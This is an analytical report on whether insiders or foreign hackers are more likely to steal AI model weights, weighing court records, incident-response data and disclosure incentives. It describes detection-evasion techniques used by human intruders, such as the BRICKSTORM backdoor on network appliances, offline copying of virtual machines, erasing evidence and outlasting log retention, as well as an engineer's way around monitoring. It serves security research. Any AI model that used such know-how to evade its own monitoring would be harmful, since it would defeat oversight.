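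Civil suits add insider cases that criminal prosecutions miss, but few hacking cases. Plaintiffs need a defendant they can serve with papers and, usually, one who can pay or obey a court order. That describes a former employee with a new job at a competitor, but a foreign army's hacking unit meets neither condition.

### Charging hackers nobody can arrest

Foreign hackers sometimes appear in criminal records. In May 2014, US prosecutors charged five officers of China's People's Liberation Army with breaking into the computers of five companies, including Westinghouse and US Steel, and a trade union. These were the first US charges against state officials for hacking of this kind. All five men remained in China, where US authorities could not arrest them, and no trial followed.

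A hacker can enter the record without being arrested, but charging one requires investigators who can connect network activity to particular people, and a government willing to reveal that it can do so. With an employee, a badge record and a work account often provide that connection. Governments also have their own reasons for announcing charges they can't enforce, such as warning other states, and may keep quiet about a hacker they are still watching.

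Charges without an arrest are also weaker evidence. Nobody cross-examined the investigators who named the five officers. Ding's lawyers challenged the evidence against him, and the judge threw out seven of his fourteen convictions as a result. The judge's reason did not concern whether Ding took the files, but the ruling shows that prosecutors' claims about who stood to gain from a theft can fail when a court examines them, which seldom happens with claims about foreign hackers.

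The comparison also depends on what researchers count. The 2014 indictment is one case with five defendants and six victims, while Ding's is one case with one defendant and one victim. Hackers and insiders are equal by number of cases, but hackers outnumber insiders five to one by defendants and six to one by victims. Ding's single prosecution also included 14 counts. News stories about a rise in prosecutions don't always make clear which of these numbers has risen.

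An insider prosecution can involve several people. Courthouse News' *Silicon Valley engineer pleads not guilty to stealing trade secrets* describes charges against three engineers with ties to Iran (a married couple and a relative), whom prosecutors accuse of taking confidential information from Google and another technology company. A researcher could reasonably count this as one case, two victim companies or three insiders.

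### Three collections of cases

Researchers have assembled much larger sets of cases than the AI industry alone provides. Three are especially relevant, and each uses different criteria for including cases.

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a *Survey of Chinese Espionage in the United States Since 2000*. It lists 224 publicly reported instances, of which CSIS classes 46% as cyber espionage, mostly by people connected to the Chinese state. An incident can be listed without a defendant, for example when a company or government has publicly attributed a hacking campaign to China, so intrusions are more likely to appear on this list than in any set of court cases.

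*A Statistical Analysis of Trade Secret Litigation in Federal Courts* (Almeling, Snyder and colleagues, 2010) examined US federal cases from 1950 to 2008 that had a written judicial opinion. In more than 85% of them, the accused party was an employee or business partner of the trade secret's owner. The study covers all industries and ended before most of the large state hacking campaigns against companies had come to light. It also leaves out disputes that settled before a written opinion and thefts by people the victim couldn't identify.

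*The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015* (Herbig, 2017) examines 209 Americans involved in espionage against their own country. Herbig wrote it for PERSEREC, a US defence research centre that studies staff vetting. These cases can help explain why people with access turn to spying and how they go about it, but they can't be used to compare insiders with outsiders, because foreign hackers can't appear among them.

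| Collection | What gets a case in | What it contains | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSIS | A public report of Chinese espionage against the US since 2000 | 224 instances, 46% of them cyber espionage | Unreported espionage; civil suits over intellectual property |
| Almeling and colleagues | A written opinion in a federal trade-secret case, 1950–2008 | More than 85% accused employees or business partners | Thieves the victim can't name; early settlements |
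| Herbig | Public evidence that an American spied, 1947–2015 | 209 people | Foreign hackers; spies nobody has identified |

Someone who read only Almeling and colleagues would conclude that people the victim knows commit most theft of secrets, while someone who read only the CSIS list would attribute nearly half of it to hackers. The two results cover different periods and kinds of theft, so they don't contradict each other, but the rules for inclusion must explain much of the gap.

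By a rough calculation, the decision to leave out lawsuits could change the share of cyber espionage in the CSIS list by almost 40 percentage points. About 103 of the list's 224 instances, or 46%, involve cyber espionage. The list excludes more than 1,200 lawsuits that American companies have brought against Chinese entities over stolen intellectual property. If 1,200 of these were added and none involved hacking, the share would fall to about 7% (103 of 1,424). That assumption is extreme, since some of the suits may involve hacking, and many may not be about employees either.

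### Spies who lasted for years

Records of caught spies also give some idea of how long insiders can go undetected. Ana Montes spied for Cuba for 16 years, and others lasted longer. John Walker, a US Navy warrant officer, sold secrets to the Soviet Union for about 17 years, and the FBI agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off for about 22. The CIA officer Aldrich Ames also worked for Moscow, for about nine years before his arrest in 1994. Others in Herbig's collection were caught before they handed anything over.

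Outside information, rather than monitoring, finally exposed some of the worst of these spies. Walker's former wife reported him to the FBI. Investigators identified Hanssen after buying material from Moscow's files on him. A tip also reopened Google's inquiry into Ding. These cases largely fit Sella Nevo's remark that much depends on whether somebody speaks up. Other thefts come to light when the stolen material is published, as when WikiLeaks released CIA hacking tools as Vault 7.

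These examples are selected too, because a spy has to be found before anyone can say how long they lasted. Those who were never found may have lasted longer, or they may have stopped early and left nothing to find. The records also omit spies who started recently and have not yet been caught. If an intelligence service recruited someone at an AI company in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made the field a priority for governments, and that person lasted as long as Montes did, the arrest would come in 2039. We would therefore expect the few years of AI prosecutions so far to contain the careless and the unlucky, however many patient spies there are.

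The absence of such court cases involving AI companies in 2026 is only weak evidence that these companies have no undiscovered spies. But the Cold War record does not show that they must be full of them, because Cold War agencies and AI companies differ in many ways, including how easily staff change jobs and how much of their work leaves a digital trace.

### Incidents that stay inside the company

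Most insider incidents that companies discover seem never to reach the police or a court. CERT, a cybersecurity centre at Carnegie Mellon University, surveyed organisations about computer crime for several years with *CSO* magazine, the US Secret Service and other partners. In the 2014 edition, the US State of Cybercrime Survey, respondents said they had handled about three-quarters of insider incidents internally, without legal action or the police. Earlier editions had similar figures. Common reasons were that the damage was too small to justify a prosecution, there wasn't enough evidence, or the organisation couldn't identify the person responsible.

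Keeping insider incidents private lowers insiders' share of court cases, which works against the bias that overrepresents them there. Google, for example, first responded to Ding by obtaining a signed promise and closing the matter. A researcher surveying Google in mid-December 2023 could have recorded this as an insider incident resolved internally.

The survey is only a limited guide to weight theft. Its respondents weren't a random sample of organisations, and it is more than a decade old. The term "insider incident" also covers many trivial acts, such as an employee looking at records without permission. A company that caught someone copying its best model would have far stronger reasons to call the FBI, including the hope of recovering the files before they left the country. It would also have stronger reasons to keep quiet if it was about to go public or had promised its customers that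 the model was secure. The three-quarters figure could therefore be too high or too low for weight theft.

Correcting the court record would also take a comparable figure for outside intrusions.

### Why court cases can't give the insider share

Combining the survey with the lawsuits shows how far the answer depends on the missing figure. Take 100 hypothetical court cases in the proportions that Almeling and colleagues found, with 85 insiders and, for simplicity, 15 outsiders. If one in four insider thefts reaches court, which is the most the survey would suggest, the 85 cases stand for 340 thefts. The 15 outside cases could stand for almost any number:

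| Share of outside thefts that reach court | Outside thefts implied | Insiders' share of all thefts |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 60 | 85% |
| 10% | 150 | 69% |
| 4% | 375 | 48% |
| 1% | 1,500 | 18% |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. The lower rows seem plausible, because companies can rarely name a foreign hacker, let alone sue one. But the one-in-four figure comes only from incidents that companies had discovered. If they discover only a fifth of insider thefts, the 85 cases represent 1,700 thefts rather than 340, and insiders would account for slightly more than half of the total even in the bottom row.

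Court records are much better evidence about how insiders operate. The Ding case shows an engineer with legitimate access getting past a well-funded monitoring system by using an ordinary notes app and having someone else swipe his badge. Seven theft convictions have so far survived the trial judge's review, so the claim that insiders steal from leading AI companies is no longer speculation. A security team can act on that without knowing whether hackers steal more, but a government dividing its effort between vetting staff and stopping hackers needs to compare the two, and court records don't allow that because so few hackers reach court.

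## Investigations of intrusions and major losses

Foreign hackers rarely reach a court, but many appear in the files of incident responders, the specialists an organisation hires when it thinks somebody has broken into its network. Responders work out how the intruder got in, what they took and how to lock them out. They can record a case without identifying the intruder, so their files include some intrusions that court records miss. The files still leave out intrusions that nobody has noticed.

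### What incident responders measure

The best-known figures come from Mandiant, a security company that Google owns. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) draws on more than 500,000 hours of investigations during 2025. One of its main measures is dwell time, the number of days an attacker is in a network before anyone detects them. The median was 14 days, up from 11 the year before but far below the 2011 median of 416.

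Although the median was short, about 12% of the intrusions had lasted more than six months when organisations learned of them, and 6% more than a year. The median for espionage was 122 days. Ransomware attackers tend to reveal themselves, but their cases aren't the main reason the overall median is so low. Organisations learned of 41.5% of all intrusions within a week, and of 40.5% when ransomware cases are excluded.

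| Who first noticed | Share of cases, 2025 | Median dwell time |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation itself | 52% | 9 days |
| An outside body, such as the police or a security company | 34% | 26 days |
| The attacker, usually through a ransom note | 14% | 7 days |

Nearly half of the victims therefore learned of the intrusion from somebody else, either the attacker or an outside party such as the police or a security company. Both kinds of notice are likely to be less common when the target is a model's weights. A thief who wants to use a model quietly won't send a ransom note. Police and security companies often discover one victim while investigating another, for example because the same hackers used one server against both. They would have less to find if a state set up servers used only against one AI company.

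### Unknown ways in

Mandiant also found that in 2025 attackers most often first got in by exploiting a software flaw (32%), followed by voice phishing (11%), in which the attacker phones staff and talks them into giving access. Insiders accounted for 6%.

It would be easy to conclude that outsiders were responsible for the other 94%, but the percentages cover only the cases in which Mandiant could identify the way in. The remainder can be large. According to Help Net Security's *Understanding 2024 cyber attack trends*, Mandiant could not tell how the attackers got in for 34% of the intrusions it handled in 2024. (The 34% of victims who heard from an outside body in 2025 is a different figure that happens to match.)

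Of every 100 cases from 2024, 34 have no known way in. Mandiant put the insider share that year at 5%. If that is a share of only the traced cases, it comes to about three of the other 66. Insiders would then account for 3% of all cases if they were behind none of the unexplained ones, and 37% if they were behind all of them. Neither extreme is plausible, but the unexplained cases outnumber the known insider cases by about ten to one, so the insider share would rise a lot if insiders were behind even a modest fraction of them.

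Some of the categories also overlap. Mandiant's category for stolen credentials (9% of traced cases in 2025) typically includes incidents where the first sign of trouble is an attacker logging in with a valid password. The first sign would be the same if an employee had sold the password. Mandiant found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials and counted those cases under insiders, although this report defines them as mixed cases. When investigators find no evidence of a bribe, Mandiant probably counts the case under stolen credentials.

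Most of the insiders in Mandiant's data were North Korean IT workers, who get hired under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for their government. Their median dwell time was 122 days, the same as for espionage. One set of investigators rarely applies the same measure to both a type of insider and hackers who spy. The match is weak evidence about weight theft, though, because a North Korean worker wants to stay on the payroll as long as possible, whereas an engineer who wants one set of weights could copy it and resign the same week.

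Someone like Linwei Ding, the Google engineer, would be unlikely to appear in these figures. Google's own security staff handled his case and then called the FBI. A company that suspects one of its engineers has less need for a firm that specialises in removing hackers. Responders' files therefore probably under-represent insiders, just as court records under-represent hackers.

The files also cover only organisations that chose to hire Mandiant. SecurityWeek, a trade news site, noted that the figures in the previous year's report describe Mandiant's clients and not attacks worldwide. Technology companies were the largest group of clients in 2025, at 17%. But the leading AI developers have their own security teams and may not need outside help, or may prefer not to hire a company owned by a competitor.

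Even the number of incidents is uncertain. A Mandiant representative told SecurityWeek that the company reports hours of work because one investigation can turn up a second intruder, or three or four separate incidents.

### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM is a backdoor, a hidden program that lets an intruder return to a system and give it commands. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) describes a campaign in which hackers whom Google's researchers link to China used it against American organisations and remained undetected for 393 days on average. The most notable targets were law firms, technology companies, online software providers and firms that do outsourced office work. The researchers think the hackers wanted more than the victims' own secrets. Some of these companies hold data that could help an attacker find new software flaws, and some have access to their customers'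 systems.

The hackers were hard to find because they installed BRICKSTORM on network appliances. Most companies rely on endpoint detection software, which watches laptops and servers for suspicious behaviour. That software doesn't run on many network appliances, such as the devices through which staff connect from home, and security teams often leave these off their inventories. The hackers probably used BRICKSTORM to capture administrators' passwords passing through the appliances. They then logged in to other systems as those administrators.

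In at least two cases the attackers copied entire virtual machines (simulated computers that run on a shared server) on which the victim kept its passwords. They read the files without switching the copied machines on, so the security software inside never started. In several other cases they logged in to a company's internal code store with valid credentials and downloaded the code as ZIP files. This is probably the closest parallel to weight theft, because the download would appear in a log as an authorised account fetching files it was allowed to fetch.

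The hackers also removed evidence of their intrusions. They deleted an account they had created to install the backdoor, and they removed BRICKSTORM from several systems, where investigators could find it only in old backups. After one victim had begun its investigation, they installed a copy programmed to stay silent for months. Yoder and colleagues never saw the group reuse a copy of the program, or a web address for controlling it, against a second victim, so finding one victim gave little help in finding the next.

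The known extent of the campaign has grown since. CyberScoop's *Officials warn about expansive, ongoing China espionage threat riding on Brickstorm malware* reports that it affected dozens of organisations and goes back at least three years, counting only what had come to light in four months. Google expected companies to keep finding traces for at least two more years, according to Gizmodo's *Google Warns That China-Linked Malware Will Haunt Networks for Years*. BRICKSTORM appeared in only 1.2% of Mandiant's investigations in 2025, so its long intrusions barely affect the median of 14 days.

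Hackers had run campaigns of this length against technology companies before BRICKSTORM. In November 2023, the Dutch newspaper NRC reported that Chinese hackers had been inside the network of NXP, a large Dutch chipmaker, from late 2017 until early 2020. They reportedly got in through employees' accounts, using passwords leaked earlier from other companies, and searched for chip designs. The intrusion was discovered when an investigation of the same group's hack of an airline, Transavia, led back to NXP, and it might otherwise have lasted longer.

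### How the evidence of entry expires

Investigators reconstruct an intrusion from logs, the records that computers keep of who connected, when and from where. Storing logs costs money, so organisations delete the old ones. Mandiant reports that many keep them for only 90 days and some for 360. Endpoint detection software typically keeps its detailed recordings for 7 to 30 days.

If a company keeps 90 days of logs and discovers an intruder who has been there for 393 days, it has no logs from the first 303 days, including the break-in. Yoder and colleagues found that traces of the break-in had been lost this way in many BRICKSTORM cases, though they could show that the hackers had exploited a previously unknown software flaw in at least one case.

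Intruders can speed up the loss of evidence. Mandiant describes a group, probably working for a state, that erased login records and changed the dates on files it had touched. Network appliances also keep little evidence in the first place. They have too little storage for much of the usual forensic work, according to Mandiant's findings in *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026).

This means that the longest intrusions are the least likely to become public cases of weight theft with a known route. A company might know that hackers had been in its network for a year but be unable to show whether they got in through a software flaw or with an employee's help. If they copied the weights during months that the logs no longer cover, the company might be unable to show that either. And if the earliest surviving trace of an intruder dates from well after the break-in, an estimate of the intrusion's length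 based on that trace will be too short.

Evidence against insiders also disappears when companies delete old logs. In late December 2023, after the tip about Ding, Google searched its old logs and found uploads that began in May 2022. If it had kept logs for only 90 days, it would have found just the 2 December upload, which it already knew about. If it had kept them for 360 days, it would have found some of the earlier uploads but missed those from the first seven months.

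Insider cases differ in that personnel records show who worked at a company and what access they had long after the logs are gone, so an investigator can still draw up a list of suspects. But if 50 people had permission to read the weights, the investigator may have nothing more than those 50 names.

### Why measured dwell times are too short

Even with good logs, dwell time can be measured only for intrusions that somebody has found. The average therefore leaves out intruders who are still inside or who left unnoticed, a problem statisticians call truncation. It matters most for recent intrusions, because those that take longest to discover haven't been found yet.

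An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose hackers start breaking into AI companies on 1 January, and new intrusions begin at an even rate throughout the year. The time to detection follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four years, so an intruder still undetected on day 1,000 is as likely to be caught that day as a new intruder is on day 1. On 31 December, a researcher lists every intrusion detected so far.

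An intrusion that began *s* years before the end of the year has been found with probability 1 − e^(−*s*/4). Averaging this over all start dates in the year gives the share found:

1 − 4 × (1 − e^(−1/4)) ≈ 0.115, or about 12%.

The researcher therefore sees about 12 of every 100 intrusions. To work out their mean dwell time, note that an intrusion found after *d* years must have begun in the first 1 − *d* of the year, or its discovery would fall after 31 December. Long dwell times are therefore less likely to enter the data, and none can exceed a year. With both integrals running from 0 to 1, the mean is:

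∫ *d*(1 − *d*)e^(−*d*/4) d*d* ÷ ∫ (1 − *d*)e^(−*d*/4) d*d* ≈ 0.32 years, or about 117 days.

The researcher would report that companies catch intruders in about four months, when the true average is four years. The dwell times themselves give almost no warning of the error, as the same calculation shows for other true averages:

| True average time to detection | Share found by the end of the year | Mean dwell time of those found |
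|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 37% | 103 days |
| 4 years | 12% | 117 days |
| 10 years | 5% | 120 days |

A tenfold difference in the true mean dwell time changes the measured mean by only 17 days. The share of intrusions found changes much more, but the researcher can't calculate it without knowing the total number of intrusions. Measuring over a longer period improves the estimate slowly. If the intrusions continued at the same rate for five years, companies would have found 43% of them by the end, with a measured mean dwell time of about 490 days, still only a third of the true average.

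Mandiant's figures don't have this problem in such an extreme form. Its investigations in 2025 included intrusions that had begun years earlier, a few of them more than five years earlier. If the number of intrusions were the same every year, and somebody eventually found every one, the average for each year's discoveries would be right. Neither condition seems likely to hold. When intrusions become more frequent, recent ones make up too many of the discoveries. With growth of 50% a year, a true average of four years would look like about 18 months. And hackers who take what they want and leave may never be found. (It is a coincidence that Mandiant's median for espionage, 122 days, is so close to the invented 117.)

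The invented example fits AI companies better than it fits Mandiant's clients as a whole. Leading models became an obvious target for spies only a few years ago, so even the oldest campaign to steal their weights may have begun recently. Public evidence from the first few years would contain mostly campaigns that were discovered quickly, as with the records of caught spies.

### The stolen Microsoft key

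A victim sometimes learns that a secret has been stolen, investigates for months with the government's help, and still can't tell how. In May and June 2023, hackers known as Storm-0558, whom Microsoft and US agencies link to China, read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The most thorough public account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a panel of officials and private experts the US government set up to study major incidents.

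The hackers had a copy of a signing key that Microsoft had created in 2016. Microsoft's systems use such keys to sign the digital passes that show a user has logged in, so anyone with a key can issue their own passes. This key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw in Microsoft's software let it also open the email of businesses and governments. A thief can copy a signing key, like model weights, and leave the original in place.

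Microsoft didn't notice that the key had gone, or that anyone was using it. The US State Department was the first victim to notice a problem, when its security staff spotted unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written and called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule relied on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. By then the hackers had been reading mail for weeks, and they took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

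Microsoft first assumed that the hackers had stolen passwords or taken over somebody's device. When it realised that they had the key, it drew up 46 hypotheses, including that an insider had stolen the key while Microsoft was creating it and that the hackers had a quantum computer capable of breaking the encryption. Nine months later the investigation was still open. Microsoft had found no sign of an intrusion into the system that manages its keys, and it could not tell the board how or when the hackers had obtained the key.

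In September 2023, however, Microsoft (2023) published a post saying that the key had most probably ended up in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when it fails, and that the hackers could have found it there after taking over an engineer's account in 2021. The post also said Microsoft had fixed the fault that let the key into the crash dump. But Microsoft had no evidence that such a crash dump existed. It told the Cyber Safety Review Board in November that the post was inaccurate, but didn't correct it until March 2024. Anyone compiling a list of thefts that winter could have recorded this explanation and cited Microsoft as the source.

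Hackers did get into Microsoft's corporate network in 2021, and the case shows how a hacker can pass for an employee. Microsoft believes that Storm-0558 took over an engineer's device at Affirmed Networks before Microsoft bought the company in April 2020. Microsoft gave the engineer an account on its corporate network, and the hackers used the device to log in as that engineer. Between April and August 2021, they looked for documents about how Microsoft manages identities and logins. Microsoft suspects that this intrusion is connected to the missing key because it knows of no other intrusion by the group into its network, but this is weak evidence because intrusions can go undetected for years.

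The start date of the email theft is also uncertain. Microsoft gave it as 15 May 2023, but the board heard that this date was based on the standard 30-day retention of logs and that the theft may have begun earlier. When the State Department contacted Microsoft on 16 June, 30 days of logs would have gone back to 17 May, close to the published start date.

Outsiders clearly stole the emails. They probably stole the key too, since a hacking group ended up with it, but an insider could have supplied it, which would make the case mixed. A dataset with one line per incident would list the case as "outside" and omit the uncertainty about how the group got the key, which was the more valuable secret.

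People discovered this theft only because the hackers had to use the key on Microsoft's live service, where a customer was watching. Someone who stole weights could use them without ever contacting the developer's systems again, so the developer would be less likely to learn of the theft from how the weights were used.

### The Shadow Brokers and Vault 7

Two losses at American intelligence agencies suggest that better-protected organisations have had similar trouble. In August 2016, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools that belonged to the National Security Agency (NSA). It released more over the following months, including EternalBlue, which other hackers used in the WannaCry ransomware attack of May 2017.

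The US government has never publicly explained how the tools got out. One theory is that NSA hackers left them on a server they were using for an operation and somebody else broke into it. Another is that an insider took them. That same August, the FBI arrested Harold Martin, an NSA contractor who had kept an enormous amount of classified material at his home. He later pleaded guilty to retaining secret documents, but prosecutors never charged him with giving anything to the Shadow Brokers.

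There may have been more than one leak. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese group had been using versions of some of the same tools since at least March 2016, months before the first release. Symantec thought the group might have reconstructed them after seeing the NSA use them in an attack.

The Shadow Brokers case is weaker evidence than the Microsoft key theft that it can be impossible to establish how a theft happened, because the NSA may well know and have chosen not to say, whereas Microsoft told an official inquiry that it didn't know. Neither theft can be counted as the work of insiders or hackers except by guesswork.

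The CIA's loss did turn out to be the work of an insider. In March 2017, WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the agency's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. That October, an internal CIA task force concluded that an employee had taken at least 180 gigabytes of data, and perhaps as much as 34 terabytes, in the spring of 2016. Senator Ron Wyden released a redacted version of the task force's report in 2020.

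According to the task force, the CIA didn't know about the theft until WikiLeaks announced it about a year later. The system that held the tools didn't monitor users' activity, the server wasn't properly audited, and staff shared administrator passwords. The task force added that if the thief had acted for a foreign state and nobody had published the material, the agency might still not have known.

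In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA software engineer, of the theft, after an earlier jury had failed to agree on the main charges. The account of how he did it therefore became public and held up at trial, but only after WikiLeaks had alerted the CIA to the theft.

The CIA failed to notice a loss that it later estimated at up to 34 terabytes, so a company can't count on noticing the theft of a leading model's weights just because the file is large. Even the CIA's lower estimate is enough data to hold a smaller model. An AI company that limits and records how much data can leave its servers should do better than the CIA did in 2016, but the task force's report is a reason to check that such limits exist.

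| What the thief took | How long before the victim knew | How it came to light | Route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip data from NXP | More than two years after the hackers got in | An investigation at another company | Outside, by NRC's account |
| Microsoft's signing key | Unknown; Microsoft created the key in 2016 | A customer noticed unusual access to its email | Never established for the key itself |
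| NSA hacking tools | Not publicly known | The Shadow Brokers published them | Not publicly established |
| CIA hacking tools | About a year | WikiLeaks published them | Insider; a jury convicted him |

### Which kind of theft is better hidden

In the last three of these cases, the theft came to light because somebody used or published the stolen material. A spy who did neither could have remained undetected, whether as a hacker or an insider. The absence of any publicly known theft of a leading model's weights is therefore compatible with a hidden intrusion, a hidden insider, both or neither.

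Old insider thefts may be harder to uncover than old hacks. Hackers usually leave a foreign program behind, and once researchers have identified it, other companies can search for it. Yoder and colleagues published a tool that scans systems for the BRICKSTORM backdoor, which some companies found by searching their old backups. An intrusion missed in 2024 could therefore still be discovered in 2027. An engineer who copied files with their own account left no such program, so there may be nothing to search for unless the logs survive and somebody has a reason to read them.

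On the other hand, investigators who suspect an insider have a limited number of people to consider. They can interview those people's colleagues and check their bank and travel records, and sometimes a former spouse reports the insider to the FBI. If a skilled hacker deletes the backdoor and waits for the logs to expire, investigators have no comparable list of suspects. The BRICKSTORM hackers removed their program from several systems, and investigators know about those systems only because the victims had kept backups.

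None of the evidence shows which of these effects is larger. Mandiant's equal medians of 122 days come closest to a direct comparison, but they cover only people who were caught, and most of the insiders were there to earn a salary. A useful comparison would need the share of thefts by each route that remain undiscovered. Incident responders can't supply that from their files, which cover only discovered cases.

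## What companies and governments disclose

When a company discovers a theft, its managers decide whether to announce it. If they call in the police or an intelligence agency, officials there face a similar decision. Some of the reasons for disclosing a theft or keeping it quiet depend on who the thief was, so these decisions can change the mix of insider thefts and outside intrusions that the public hears about.

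### The 2023 breach of OpenAI

Early in 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's newest technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models, according to *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times story republished in Malaysia's The Star. The Indian Express adds that the details concerned GPT-4 and that, by OpenAI's account, the hacker saw only Slack channels open to the whole company.

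OpenAI's executives told the staff about the hack at a meeting in April 2023, and also told the board. They didn't tell the public, because the hacker had stolen no information about customers or partners. They didn't tell the FBI either, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government, and so saw no threat to national security.

Without asking the FBI, OpenAI concluded that the hacker was not a spy. It may have been right, but the FBI can compare an intruder's tools and servers with those from other cases, which a company can rarely do alone.

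The breach became public through a former employee and two anonymous sources. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, had sent the board a memo after the breach, arguing that the company was doing too little to keep out the Chinese government. OpenAI fired him in the spring of 2024. He called the dismissal political, but OpenAI denied that his security concerns had caused it. He then alluded to the breach on a podcast, and in July the New York Times published the two sources' account. OpenAI told TechRepublic that it had "identified and fixed the underlying issue".

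About fifteen months had passed since the staff meeting. If a whole company can keep a secret that long, a few people on its security team could probably keep one much longer. The same week, Fortune (2024) reported, an engineer publicly pointed out that ChatGPT's Mac app stored users' conversations without encryption, and OpenAI fixed it. Outsiders could find that flaw by examining the app, but they could not discover the breach that way.

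The delay would have distorted any count made in the meantime. Someone listing thefts of secrets from AI companies in the spring of 2024 would have found one alleged insider and no intruders. They would have known about Linwei Ding, the Google engineer US prosecutors charged that March, but not about the OpenAI hacker.

### Operation Aurora

In mid-December 2009, Google discovered that hackers in China had broken into its corporate network and stolen intellectual property. It announced this a month later in a blog post, *A new approach to China* (2010), and said the attack had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. The campaign became known as Operation Aurora.

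According to Fandom's wiki article *Operation Aurora*, only Adobe, Juniper Networks and Rackspace joined Google in publicly confirming that the hackers had targeted them. News reports also named Yahoo, Symantec, Northrop Grumman, Morgan Stanley and Dow Chemical as targets. Three confirmations from at least twenty companies is a rate of at most 15%, although some of the others may have kept the hackers out and had little to announce.

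Google's reasons for disclosing the attack were unusual. Ars Technica noted at the time that companies seldom disclose such attacks because the news might worry their customers. Google said it did so out of a commitment to transparency, but it was also in a dispute with the Chinese government over censorship. In the same post, it announced that it would stop censoring its Chinese search results, and the attack helped explain that decision. A company that hoped to keep selling in China had a strong reason not to draw attention to the hackers.

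If Google had said nothing, the public might never have heard of any of the victims. One company's decision can therefore determine whether several intrusions become public. Insider thefts seldom come in batches like this, because an employee usually steals from one employer. So the number of known intrusions is likely to vary more from year to year than the number of known insider thefts.

### What share prices suggest about hidden attacks

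In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) tried to measure what companies hide. They studied 276 attacks on 156 US-listed companies between 2010 and 2015. They counted an attack as withheld if the company had known about it for at least two days without disclosing it and someone outside the company then discovered it. They then compared each company's share performance with the market's once investors knew about the attack.

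| How the attack came out | Attacks | Share price after three days | Share price after a month |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 143 | −0.33% | −0.72% |
| The company withheld it and an outsider found it | 47 | −1.47% | −3.56% |
| An outsider found it and the company treated it as immaterial | 86 | +0.27% | +0.95% |

Cyberattacks that companies withheld cost shareholders about five times as much over a month as those they disclosed. Amir and colleagues concluded that managers tend to disclose milder attacks and hide serious ones. If companies treat the theft of model weights the same way, the public would be least likely to hear about the most serious thefts.

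They also estimated when a manager would rather confess. Silence has a cost too, because investors who suspect that companies are hiding attacks will pay a little less for the shares of any company that says nothing. In the model they used, a manager discloses an attack only if doing so would cost less than this discount. The estimate takes three steps:

1. Disclosed attacks reduced the share price by 0.72% on average. If the losses from disclosed attacks are spread evenly between zero and the largest loss a manager would disclose, that largest loss is twice the average, or 1.44%.
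2. Withheld attacks reduced it by 3.56% on average once they came out. Amir and colleagues took this as the typical size of a hidden loss.
3. At the largest loss a manager would disclose, disclosure and silence cost the same. The discount for silence is the hidden loss multiplied by the probability, in investors' minds, that the company is hiding one. So 1.44% = *p* × 3.56%, which gives *p* ≈ 40%.

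Managers therefore seem to disclose an attack only once investors think there is about a 40% chance that it has happened (45% using the three-day figures). When hackers steal card numbers, customers notice strange payments and suspicion grows quickly. Target, the US retailer, disclosed the theft of 40 million customers' card details only after outsiders had discovered it. Stolen weights don't cause customers that sort of trouble, so investors may never become suspicious enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

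The study has several weaknesses as a guide to weight theft. Every withheld attack in it eventually became public, so it can't show how many others stayed secret or how serious those were. Share prices may also have fallen partly because investors were punishing the secrecy itself. Amir and colleagues still found withheld attacks more severe when they used other measures, but that evidence is weaker. On an index of severity from 0 to 10, withheld attacks averaged 4.92 and disclosed ones 4.32, a gap that chance could plausibly explain. Companies' own estimates of the damage were also higher for withheld attacks, but they covered only 32 of the attacks.

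About three-quarters of the attacks exposed confidential records such as card details and passwords. Amir and colleagues put thefts of intellectual property, the closest match to stolen weights, in the same category as attacks that knock a website offline, so the results don't separate the two. The results also don't compare insiders with hackers.

Technology companies accounted for 22% of the disclosed attacks in the sample but only 9% of the withheld ones. Leaving aside attacks that companies treated as immaterial, this means technology companies withheld about 12% of the attacks they suffered, compared with about 28% for other companies. This is mildly encouraging for AI, but the companies that disclosed attacks also had more stock-market analysts following them, and privately owned AI developers have no stock for analysts to follow.

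### Reasons to stay quiet and reasons to speak

Companies that keep an attack quiet usually argue that it was too minor to matter. In *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), a summary of the same research, Amir, Levi and Livne suggest that the real reason is probably fear of lawsuits, which follow almost every disclosure. The same fear can lead a company to disclose an attack it expects to become public anyway, since investors may also sue over the concealment.

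Managers may also have a personal reason to delay disclosure, because it gives them time to sell shares before the bad news becomes public. Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found that managers were more inclined to trade on their knowledge of an attack when disclosure was left to their discretion than when state law clearly required it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both been planning to list on the stock market, and news of a theft could lower the share price or delay the listing. But US securities law lets investors sue a company whose prospectus leaves out something important. A developer might therefore keep a theft quiet for years and then disclose it shortly before going public, which would make thefts appear to cluster around that date.

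The effect of a theft on a company's reputation depends partly on whether an insider or a hacker did it. An insider theft can be embarrassing, as Google found at Ding's trial. A break-in by a foreign intelligence service is easier to excuse, since few people expect a company to hold off a state on its own. But customers may worry more about a break-in, because hackers who reached the weights might also have read customers' data. So it isn't clear which a company would rather admit to.

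A developer may also want publicity. It can't arrest a foreign hacker or impose sanctions, so it may need the government's help, and a public accusation puts pressure on officials to act. When Anthropic accused Chinese firms of distilling its models in February 2026, it argued that their campaigns strengthened the case for restricting exports of advanced chips to China. Proof that China had stolen weights would strengthen that case further, but a theft by an engineer with a grudge would not.

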